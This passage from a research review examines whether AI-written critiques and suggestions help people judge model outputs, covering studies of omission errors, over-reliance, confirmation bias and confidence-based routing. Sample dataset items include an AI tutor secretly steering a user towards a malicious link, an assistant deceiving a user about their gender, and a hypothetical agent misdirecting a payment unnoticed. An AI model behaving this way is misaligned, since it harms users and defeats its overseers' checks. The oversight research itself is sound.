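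None of these figures gives t or k, because nobody independently established which comments were true. A company could measure both by having experts who know the project check a random sample of comments, including the ignored ones, or by mixing in a few false comments, as Riley and colleagues did. Adding false comments would take developers' time and might make them trust the tool less, so it would be easier to justify with paid raters than in everyday software development.

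## How the model's list changes where people look

The model's list can draw a reviewer's attention away from flaws it leaves out, so a reviewer who deletes every false claim can still submit a poor critique. Each comment gives the reviewer something definite to check, and after the last one they may feel finished without having searched the work itself for flaws the model missed. Such omission errors lower *a*, the share of the model's missed flaws that the person finds, which makes it harder for the team to break even.

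### Omission errors before language models

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students took simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automatic aid that signaled when the map or a gauge needed a response, but it gave no signal for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall (89 against 84), because it helped them with the rest.

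On average, the students with the aid underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. The experimenters had told them that the aid was imperfect and that the instruments were always accurate.

Lyell and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prescribing experiment. Students missed the unsafe medicine in 8% of cases when the software flagged it, in 49% when there were no alerts, and in 78% when the software flagged a safe medicine instead, even though they had been told to always double-check the software against a drug reference. The false alert may explain part of the increase, since it gave students something else to investigate.

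It is tempting to put such errors down to complacency. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, argue that this is too simple. They draw on their research into breast screening, where software highlights suspicious areas of an X-ray, and describe several ways in which an error can arise:

- The reader cuts the search short.
- The reader searches everything but wants stronger evidence before acting on something that the software hasn't highlighted.
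- The reader spends so long on false prompts that little time or concentration is left for the search.

The model's list can take reviewers' time away from other problems even if they don't trust the model. For example, a reviewer who spends half an hour checking whether `Crypto` or `Cryptodome` is the right name for a library has less time to notice that `encrypt()` fails on ordinary text. Warning reviewers not to trust the model wouldn't solve this and might make it worse, because suspicious reviewers investigate more of its comments.

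### Tracking radiologists' eyes

Radiology has the most direct evidence on where people look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 breast X-rays with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions. With the AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds on the area containing a lesion instead of 4.4. They also distinguished cancers from healthy breasts more accurately. Looking at less of the image was therefore efficient on average. But any harm from it would occur mainly where the AI had missed a cancer, and an average over all cases can't show that harm.

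*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite change in a pilot study of chest X-rays. When boxes correctly marked a lesion, the share of the lungs that radiologists looked at rose by 10.5 percentage points, and they took 4.9 seconds longer. But the study had only three radiologists, and all of them read the images with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later, so familiarity may explain some of the difference.

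The pilot also included 12 images with a lesion and no box. One radiologist found eight of these lesions in the session without boxes, but only two in the session where other images had boxes. This radiologist also read fastest and agreed with the boxes most often. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes. With so few images, this is only suggestive, but an average over reviewers could hide a few who stop searching. Similarly, a few translators accounted for many of the false marks that survived revision.

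### Developers who start from a GPT-4 review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on omission errors in written critiques, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. In it, 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience reviewed 12 small programs, which were Java and Python versions of six projects, such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe.

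The researchers planted 48 issues in the programs, between one and seven in each. Most of them, such as duplicated code or documentation that didn't match what the program did, made the code slower or harder to maintain. The rest were functional defects, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16. The researchers avoided very obvious errors, such as ones that crash the program.

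They collected 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

- **No help.** The developer wrote a review from scratch.
- **GPT-4's review.** The developer started from a review that GPT-4 had written in response to a one-line request. On average it named 42% of the planted issues.
- **Complete review.** The developer started from a review that named every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote it themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the developers that it was automatically generated.

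In both assisted conditions the critique was pre-filled, as in the CriticGPT experiment.

| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided (mean) | | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, issues kept (mean) | | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
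| Total time in minutes (mean / median) | 42 / 37 | 56 / 42 | 57 / 50 |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues on average, but the totals in the table give 81%. The figures probably differ because the 89% is an average of each review's percentage. If so, developers must have deleted a larger share of the longer lists.

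### More issues, but not more of the planted ones

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported about four more issues than those without help, but they found no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the other issues that unassisted developers found and 1.6 for the other issues from GPT-4. One low-rated GPT-4 comment was that a method's logic was sound but might benefit from explanatory comments. The raters agreed only modestly, though they rarely gave opposite ratings.

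Tufano and colleagues conclude that people found more low-severity issues with GPT-4's help, but not more high-severity ones. They use "high-severity" to mean the planted issues, many of which concerned maintainability and would not have broken the program.

The result on planted issues is the best evidence that the list discouraged searching. Unassisted developers found half of the planted issues. If developers with the list had also found half of the issues that GPT-4 missed, their final reviews would have included about 71% of the planted issues (42% from the list plus half of the remaining 58%), but they included only 50%. This implies that the developers found only about 14% to 22% of what GPT-4 missed, depending on how many of its correct comments they deleted. The estimate is rough because it mixes means with medians, and the issues that GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people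 too.

On planted issues, the team did slightly better than the model alone but no better than the person alone. This is unusual, because a team that doesn't achieve synergy normally still beats the person.

Tufano and colleagues also found that assisted developers commented on the same lines of code as each other more often than unassisted developers did, although individual reviews covered about as many lines in every condition. In one program, three unassisted developers reported eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented. Three developers who had GPT-4's review reported three such issues.

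Overlap in comments is limited evidence that the model's list narrows people's attention, because two people who keep the same comments from the same list will comment on the same lines even if both also search the whole program. Comments also show only what people chose to report, which may be a small part of what they looked at.

The loss of variety can matter even if everyone searches as much as before. One reason a company pays two people to review the same answer is that they notice different things. If both start from the same model's list, the second review adds less.

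### What the complete review isolates

Unlike the model's reviews, the complete review misses none of the planted issues and makes no false claims. Developers who received it kept practically all of its comments but saved no time. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those who wrote a review from scratch. Tufano and colleagues attribute this to the need to understand each comment and check it against the code. A better model might therefore improve reviews without making them quicker, at least while people still check its comments.

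The list in this condition included every planted issue and no false claims, so the condition can't show whether people miss planted issues that a list leaves out or whether they would have rejected false claims. They were right to keep everything here, but they might have kept a false comment just as readily.

A short, accurate list of issues didn't seem to reduce how many others developers found. Unassisted developers reported 7.7 issues, of which roughly two were planted, leaving between five and six others. Developers given the complete review added 5.6 issues to the ones it listed. This comparison is rough, and it isn't possible for GPT-4's list because nobody knows how many of its issues the developers would have found by themselves.

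### Small programs and few reviews

With 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Tufano and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's review changed the odds of finding a planted issue by almost exactly zero. But if unassisted developers find half of the issues, the 95% interval around that estimate runs from about a third to two thirds of issues found with GPT-4's help. The finding that help saved no time is also uncertain. Assisted reviews took longer on average, but the difference was not significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors.

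The programs were 75 to 528 lines long, short enough for a developer to read in one sitting. Nobody can read all of a large project, so a list might narrow people's attention more, or it might lead them to a file they would never have opened. GPT-4 also worked from a basic prompt, while today's model reviewers can run code and would miss fewer issues.

Earlier experiments summarized by Tufano and colleagues show that code reviewers' attention is easy to steer even without AI. Fregnan and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to notice a bug if its file came early in the list of changes. Spadini and colleagues found that existing comments helped reviewers notice certain kinds of bug they would otherwise have overlooked, so a list can sometimes also improve a search.

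The experiment is still often cited for this risk. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a benchmark of AI code reviewers, cites it as a reason not to over-trust them. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers were often worried that over-reliance on AI leads to shallower review. Developers also deliberately use AI to decide which parts of a change to focus on, which helps only if the AI picks the right parts.

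### Research that confirms the model's answer

A model can also influence a search by giving the person a conclusion to test. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people judged which of two answers to a question was correct. The questions came from contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers chose these subjects so that most participants would know little about them. Participants in both studies knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right 75% of the time.

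In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. They gave an initial probability for each answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then gave a final probability. They could not use the internet. The researchers tried two interventions:

- Half of the participants first read an argument by the model for each of the two answers. The aim was to make them consider that the model's preferred answer might be wrong.
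- Half knew that they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model helped another AI answer similar questions.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4 and ranked by priority. One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 wrote that the two options differed in one word, which it translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other, and it picked the option with "cry". Its research list included looking up both words.

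| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| *First study* | |
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| After talking to it | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and talking to it | 73% |
| *Second study* | |
| GPT-4's answer and online research | 74% |
| The same, with GPT-4's research list | 73% |
| Online research alone (10 people) | 73% |
| *The model alone, in both studies* | 75% |

No group did better than the model alone. In the first study, people who talked to the model without reading the two arguments did significantly worse than the model. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model's answer was wrong, but had no significant effect on overall accuracy. The bonus made no detectable difference.

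People did resist some of the model's errors. Each participant in the first study had one question that the model had answered wrongly when asked directly, and 72 of the 192 participants still got that question right. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the correct answer this time. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

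The research list in the second study is the closest parallel to a critique, because it showed people where to look. It didn't help them catch GPT-4's mistakes. People with and without the list moved equally far towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, but those with the list moved less towards it when it was right. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert to useful information, so people may have spent research time on unhelpful questions.

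People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency of people to look for and favour evidence that supports what they already believe. Someone who confirms three of the model's supporting facts may become surer of its conclusion, even though the fourth is wrong.

However, the questions were hard, and online sources may have misled people whatever they believed beforehand. The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer also got about 27% of the questions wrong. If they tended to miss the same questions as GPT-4, misleading sources would explain much of the result. If they missed different ones, the result was probably caused by seeing GPT-4's wrong answer.

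Those ten people's scores also varied much more than those of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored about 88% and 90%, higher than everyone in the assisted groups, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost everyone in those groups. The assisted groups' scores clustered near GPT-4's own 75%, which resembles the loss of variety among developers who shared a list. This suggests that seeing a model's answer may help weak judges but hold back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish that, and the researchers had not assigned them at random.

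Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly. The reanalysis suggests that people may have relied on their own knowledge when they had it, deferred to the model otherwise, and found few errors by questioning it. Alternatively, harder questions may have led to longer conversations. If the first explanation is right, the team's advantage will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

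### Translators who kept searching

The translators in the study by Riley and colleagues seem to have behaved quite differently. They added about two error marks for every one a machine had given them. After deletions, they finished with about 245 marks per 100 machine marks in Chinese-English and 277 in English-German, while people who started without any marks made about 270. Translators who started from the machine's marks therefore still seem to have found roughly their usual number of errors.

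Part of the contrast with the developers comes from measuring additions relative to the length of the starting list. Developers who started from GPT-4's review added about 4.7 issues to a list of 8.8, or 53 for every 100 already listed. With the complete review, they added 5.6 to a list of 4.0, or 140 per 100. Translators also added far fewer marks in proportion when they revised a colleague's fuller list, as we would expect if a short list leaves more to find. Nobody planted errors for the translators to find, so we don't know whether they missed important ones they would have found alone.

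If a real difference remains, several things could explain it. These are conjectures, because no experiment has varied them one at a time:

- **Length of the list.** GPT-4's review named more issues than an unassisted developer usually reported, so it could pass for a finished review. The machine's marks on the translations were so sparse that a professional would probably see at once that some were missing.
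- **Expertise and routine.** The developers were experienced too, but the translators regularly did this exact task. They worked on short segments with the source alongside, which may encourage people to read everything. A reviewer of code can more easily jump from one comment to the next.
- **Instructions.** The translators didn't know where the marks came from. The developers knew that their lists were automatic, and the participants in the confirmation-bias studies knew that the model was usually right, which may have given them a reason to stop early.
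- **Pay.** This seems the least likely explanation. The freelancers earned $17.50 per question, and a later group could also earn $15 for each correct answer, but that group still grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. The research list did no measurable harm in the later group, unlike in the first, but the instructions had changed as well and the group was smaller.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before they see the model's review. The model then can't influence the first search, though reviewers wouldn't save time. The experiment didn't test this order, so it is unknown whether people would search as thoroughly if they knew a model's list was coming.

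## Whether assisted people judge more accurately, and which kind of help works

A rater who supplies training data for a language model has to give a verdict, such as which of two answers is better. A critique helps with that only if people who read it reach the right verdict more often. In most experiments on this question, researchers gave people help other than written critiques, such as suggested answers or search results, and counted how many questions they got right. The results still matter for critiques because anyone who reads one also has to decide when to accept a model's opinion.

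### Critiques and right answers

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques from an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors pick the correct solution to hard competition problems. In the 2022 study of summaries, model-written critiques also had no clear effect on people's choices.

A list of flaws may not help a reader choose the correct program, because a competition program either works or doesn't. If a critic makes four comments on each of two programs, the reader has to work out which of the eight describe a flaw that would make a program fail, and then whether those comments are true. On a hard problem, this could take almost as much skill as solving it. The result is also compatible with a small benefit.

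Conversation with a model worked better in the 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues that Recchia and colleagues reanalysed. McAleese and colleagues note that the teams outperformed both people alone and the model alone on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. But people had far more to contribute alongside the models of 2022 than they do alongside current ones.

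### Giving people the cases that the model doubts

Jain and colleagues tested people's fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. In a representative example, the answer is about why some lakes are green, and the rater judges whether the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" is accurate. Three specially trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the answer key.

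The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check such sentences. It splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, quotes relevant passages, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no help from the AI checker, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% when the researchers took a majority vote. (An appendix to the study gives 84.7% for the same vote, which is still below the AI.)

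People could nevertheless improve on the AI if they judged only the sentences it was unsure about. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority 71.3%. Using the people's verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This method is called routing, and its gain is easy to calculate:

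gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Here that is 280/1,918 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points. Jain and colleagues picked the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the true gain is probably a little smaller. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

In routing, nobody sees anyone else's answer, so over-reliance can't occur. The equivalent for critiques would be to have people review only the answers the critic was unsure how to judge, without seeing the critic's list.

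### Evidence without a conclusion

Jain and colleagues then tried to use the AI checker to help people with the sentences sent to them. The checker was less accurate on these sentences than the people were, so it was not obvious that it could help. The researchers divided online workers into ten groups of about 72. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the checker's output.

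| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

These accuracies are for individuals, not majorities. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Jain and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, this group did significantly worse than unassisted people, which is over-reliance.

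Fuller output helped the most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out. Showing only the search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

The likely reason is that a wrong verdict can rest on sound evidence. In one sample output, the checker checks whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It quotes one source for an adult's daily requirement (40 mg) and another for the amount in 100 grams of strawberries (58.8 mg). Its verdict is right, but if it had mixed up the two numbers, a person who saw only the quotations could still have compared them correctly, while someone who also saw an explanation and a verdict might not have bothered.

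Selecting the quotations also seems to have mattered. People who saw only the raw search results took the longest of any group, but at 68.7% they were hardly more accurate than people with no help. So the extra time spent reading can't alone explain why quotations worked.

Several obvious remedies for over-reliance failed:

- **Warnings.** Everyone who had help read repeated warnings that the AI's output might be misleading.
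- **Money.** In a follow-up, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Those who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted people when the AI was wrong.
- **Opposing arguments.** One group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but at 64.9% they were no more accurate than unassisted people. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

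The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. A gain as large as the one from quotations would arise by chance only about 2% of the time in a single comparison, but Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with none, which makes at least one such chance gain more likely. Quotations also didn't significantly outperform the fuller output across all 280 sentences.

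If the rates in the table held for other sentences, showing people the fuller output, including the AI's verdict, would beat showing them quotations alone only where the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Where it was right more than about 76% of the time, accepting its verdict without asking a person would be better still. Showing people the verdict would therefore be the best choice only in the narrow range between those two figures.

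A critique is closer to the fuller output than to the quotations, because each comment asserts that something is wrong. A critic could instead put the suspicious line of code beside the relevant passage of documentation and let the reviewer draw the conclusion. Jain and colleagues didn't test written critiques, so we don't know whether their result applies to them.

### The effect of practice

Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence to take majority votes, so they repeated the quotation condition with 264 people. The majority was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and combining the majority verdicts with the AI's gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%.

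This is the study's best result, but comparing it with the 89.3% from the first round of the experiment is not quite fair. The researchers opened the later run to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its participants had probably had more practice.

Accuracy can improve with practice. In a final round, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Some of them had also done fact-checking for other teams in the meantime.

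| Who judged the doubtful sentences | Overall accuracy, earlier rounds | Overall accuracy, final round |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| People without help | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| People with search results and quotations | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| People with quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | | 88.9% |

With practised raters, quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Practice might also explain up to half of the earlier improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%. The fullest output now lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

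Perhaps people had learned to find good sources without the AI's help, while its wrong verdicts could still mislead them. If so, help that worked in the first week may not work months later, and a company that employs the same raters for that long would have to keep an unassisted group for comparison.

Routing kept its advantage throughout. In the final round, people judged all 1,918 sentences and were less accurate overall than the AI, whatever help they had. They improved on its accuracy only when they handled the cases where its confidence was low.

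### Two suggested answers

Xu and colleagues tried to extend this work beyond fact-checking. They collected questions on science, long stories, logic puzzles and searchable facts, along with transcripts in which an AI assistant might be behaving deceptively. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions, while the majority answer from unassisted people was right on 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which helps explain why routing gained just 0.4 points, as reported earlier.

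The researchers tested help on 122 of the questions where the model was least confident, after setting others aside to tune the method. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

When the model's answer was right, help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points, from 43.5% to 60.9%. When the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%, a gain that was not statistically significant. People adopted one of the suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

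Xu and colleagues interpret the contrast as over-reliance, which the data fit but don't establish. On the questions the model got wrong, people with help did no worse than unassisted people, so on average they did not give up better judgements. The two gains differ by about 12 points, but if we take the published margins of error at face value, the 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to 26, so there may be no real difference. Unassisted participants could also consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, which would narrow the contrast with assisted people.

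Individual questions show clearer signs of harm. In 15 cases, both suggestions were wrong and the assisted majority followed them to a wrong answer, although the unassisted majority had been right. In 18 others, the assisted majority was right despite two wrong suggestions. Many of the 15 harmful cases involved tedious work, such as evaluating a deeply nested logical expression. A careful person could work these out, but accepting a suggestion took less effort. Others were matters of taste or culture, such as which caption for a cartoon was funniest.

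Suggestions helped most when they were easy to check. A person who has missed a detail in a long story can find it quickly once someone proposes an answer. This supports the assumption behind critique, that checking a flaw is easier than finding it, but only for some tasks. When checking means redoing a whole calculation, people may accept the suggestion without checking it.

### Losing the question

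Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini divide each question into smaller ones. The model answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the model combined all the answers into a final one. On average, it produced about nine smaller questions and passed 20% of them to people.

This help worked for questions that need several separate facts. On one set of 20, the majority got 11 right with it, compared with 9 for unassisted people and 6 for the model. On 12 graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 6 right to 1. The model was often confident in wrong intermediate steps, and nobody checked them.

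On the 17 deception transcripts it got none right, while majority votes of unassisted people got nine right. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tries to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model divided this transcript into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None of the questions was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so people had no chance to say that it was.

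The numbers are small, but it is easy to imagine a critique failing this way. A critic asked to review an AI agent's work could list ten real problems with a spreadsheet and not mention that the agent had sent money to the wrong account. A reviewer who checked every comment on the list would still miss the transfer.

### Corrections lost with help

Shi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 3,957 items from eight datasets, 416 raters and 35,613 judgements. They chose tasks related to AI safety, such as deciding whether an assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers used their most common answer.

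The opportunity is the share of items that people get right and the model gets wrong (12.7% for unassisted people and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and the risk is the share that people get wrong and the model gets right (15.5%). A perfect router, which picks a right answer whenever either side has one, would beat the more accurate side by the smaller of these two shares.

If people's errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, their separate accuracies would imply an opportunity of about 21.7%. The actual opportunity was about nine points lower because people and the model tended to fail on the same items. Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash shared even more of their errors. A perfect router between the two models would have reached 74.9% on the test items, compared with 78% to 79% for one between people and either model, even though people were slightly less accurate than both models.

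The study tried two kinds of help, both adapted from Xu and colleagues. Sonnet suggested three answers with reasons, in random order and without showing its confidence. Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could edit. People's overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three suggestions, and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

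These small changes combine larger gains in accuracy on items that the models got right with larger losses on items that they got wrong. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with suggestions. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with smaller questions. The opportunity therefore shrank from 12.7% to about 7% for Sonnet, and from 13.2% to about 8% for Gemini.

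The table sets these changes beside those from the earlier studies, in percentage points relative to unassisted people.

| Help | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | about +15 | about −16 |
| Two suggested answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3 |
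| Three suggested answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Smaller questions, mostly answered in advance (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

In the study by Xu and colleagues, which looks like an exception, unassisted participants were right on only 19.3% of the questions that the model got wrong, so they had few correct judgements to lose. People lost the most in the studies where unassisted participants were right more often on such questions.

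When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong, people who chose from a list of its suggestions rarely picked the right one, even though it was on the list. They picked it only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% of the time on a task about which reply a user preferred. They couldn't see how Sonnet ranked the answers, so they were not deferring to its ranking. They may have found its reasons for the wrong answer more convincing.

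In one example, an assistant tells a user that people of "my demographic" are less likely to have an eating disorder, which presumes that the user is male. When asked about the user's gender, it says it has no information. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive, which matched the answer key. The assisted raters saw an explanation that the second reply was truthful, and two of the three judged it not deceptive. The explanation is plausible if one reads the second reply on its own.

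The smaller questions were much like a pre-filled critique. On a quiz about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them. People were reviewing the model's work and could submit it unchanged.

### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They collected data for the conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to conditions at random. The unassisted group on the robot task had only 11 people, so a few unusually careful raters could have affected its score.

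However, differences between the groups of raters are unlikely to explain why assisted people did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. A weaker group would have done worse on all the items. We would expect this pattern if the model's output influenced the assisted people. It is less clear which kind of help does more damage, because each kind came from a different model.

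Two other features of the study make the size of the effect harder to interpret. The models that wrote the suggestions couldn't search the web, even on factual questions that required it. On one such set, suggestions lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points, and a model with a search tool would probably have done less harm. Some answer keys may also be wrong. Shi and colleagues examined one transcript on which assisted raters had seemingly over-relied on the model, and found that the model was right that the AI agent in it had leaked data.

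They also describe two mistakes they caught in their own data. At first, one set of questions had about seven unassisted ratings per item and only three assisted ones. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the unequal group sizes made help appear harmful. On the cultural quiz, their software discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of formatting but almost no assisted ones, which made help look better than it was. Either mistake could affect any comparison of teams with people alone.

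### Why routing added so little

Even without help, people's corrections are useful only if a system selects the right cases for them. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures. For each, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which should inflate the results. Accuracy still averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Pooled over all the test items, the best rule for routing between unassisted people and Sonnet gained about 0.9 points over Sonnet alone, while a perfect router would have gained 12.

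Routing worked for Jain and colleagues because their AI's confidence tracked its accuracy and because people were clearly better on the cases where its confidence was low. Neither condition always holds. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the majority answer from people was slightly less accurate than the model's, even on the questions that were hardest for the model. On the deception transcripts, the model's confidence was no higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. Rescaling the confidence scores can't fix this, because they don't indicate which answers are wrong.

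This method works worst when the model is confidently wrong. On unsafe robot tasks, one rule discarded 39 correct refusals by people because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked it. A rule fitted to Gemini's confidence always chose the model's answer, so it used none of the 418 corrections that people could have made.

Another approach is to assign each question to a person or the AI according to its type. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people were good at spotting social manipulation, such as an assistant fishing for a researcher's email address, while the model was better at spotting technical threats such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned such observations into written instructions, which another model used to decide who should answer each question. On average, this was about one point less accurate than the AI alone, though the difference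 was not significant. Patterns from one set of tasks did not carry over to another.

Combining help with routing didn't improve accuracy either. With Gemini's smaller questions, people became more confident, so the router chose their answers more often, but those answers contained fewer useful corrections. The combined system was 0.5 points less accurate than one with unassisted people, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

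Shi and colleagues recommend testing two changes: showing people evidence without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did, and asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice. They want these tests to include answers that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Jain and colleagues tested the kinds of help mainly on sentences where the AI had low confidence, so their best result is weak evidence of how well people would catch high-confidence errors, which would never reach a person if confidence scores decided what people check.

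## Randomised trials with conference referees and teaching assistants

Several trials since 2024 have tested a model's help with critiques that people write as part of their job. The participants were referees who review papers for scientific conferences and teaching assistants who comment on students' work. The trials chose at random either which people could have the help or which of their critiques it would cover. Researchers have tried having the person judge first and having the model advise first.

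The kinds of error that over-reliance can cause depend on whether the person or the model works first. If a referee writes a full review before a model comments on it, the model is unlikely to cause omission errors but can still cause commission errors. If the model drafts the review and the referee edits it, both kinds are possible.

Having reviewers submit their reviews before they see a model's report may not fully protect their own search for problems. Gans (2026) points out in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* that the report can still change what reviewers investigate if they know in advance which issues it will check. For example, a referee who expects a model to check the statistics may not check them.

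### A model that comments on finished reviews

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest trial in which people wrote critiques before a model gave feedback. It took place in late 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews for the 2025 conference to receive the model's feedback and used the other 22,364 as the control group. The feedback arrived about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review, and only the reviewer and the program chairs could see it. Reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the feedback.

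The system checked reviews for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers deliberately didn't design it to suggest new criticisms, so finding further flaws in the paper was still up to the reviewer.

Each review went through a series of steps, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

1. Two copies of the model read the paper and the review, and each wrote comments on the review.
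2. Another copy merged the two lists.
3. Another checked the comments for accuracy and clarity, and removed superficial ones and nitpicks.
4. Another paired each remaining comment with the passage of the review it referred to.
5. Four automated tests checked that the feedback made constructive suggestions, addressed the reviewer, did more than restate the review and had the right format. If it failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it posted nothing.

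The whole process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review. The four final tests didn't check whether the feedback was true, so its accuracy depended on the third step. To limit the risk of false feedback, the system had to quote the paper before telling reviewers that they had overlooked something. It therefore rarely told them this, and most of its comments asked them to be more specific. The trial is thus weak evidence on whether a model can help people remove false claims from their own critiques.

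### What the reviewers changed

The system posted feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews. It posted none on 2,692 that it classed as good enough already, or on 829 for which its feedback failed the tests. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The 26.6% leaves out the selected reviews that got no feedback, so this isn't quite a randomised comparison. Reviewers revised at least 22.4% of all the selected reviews, so selection raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

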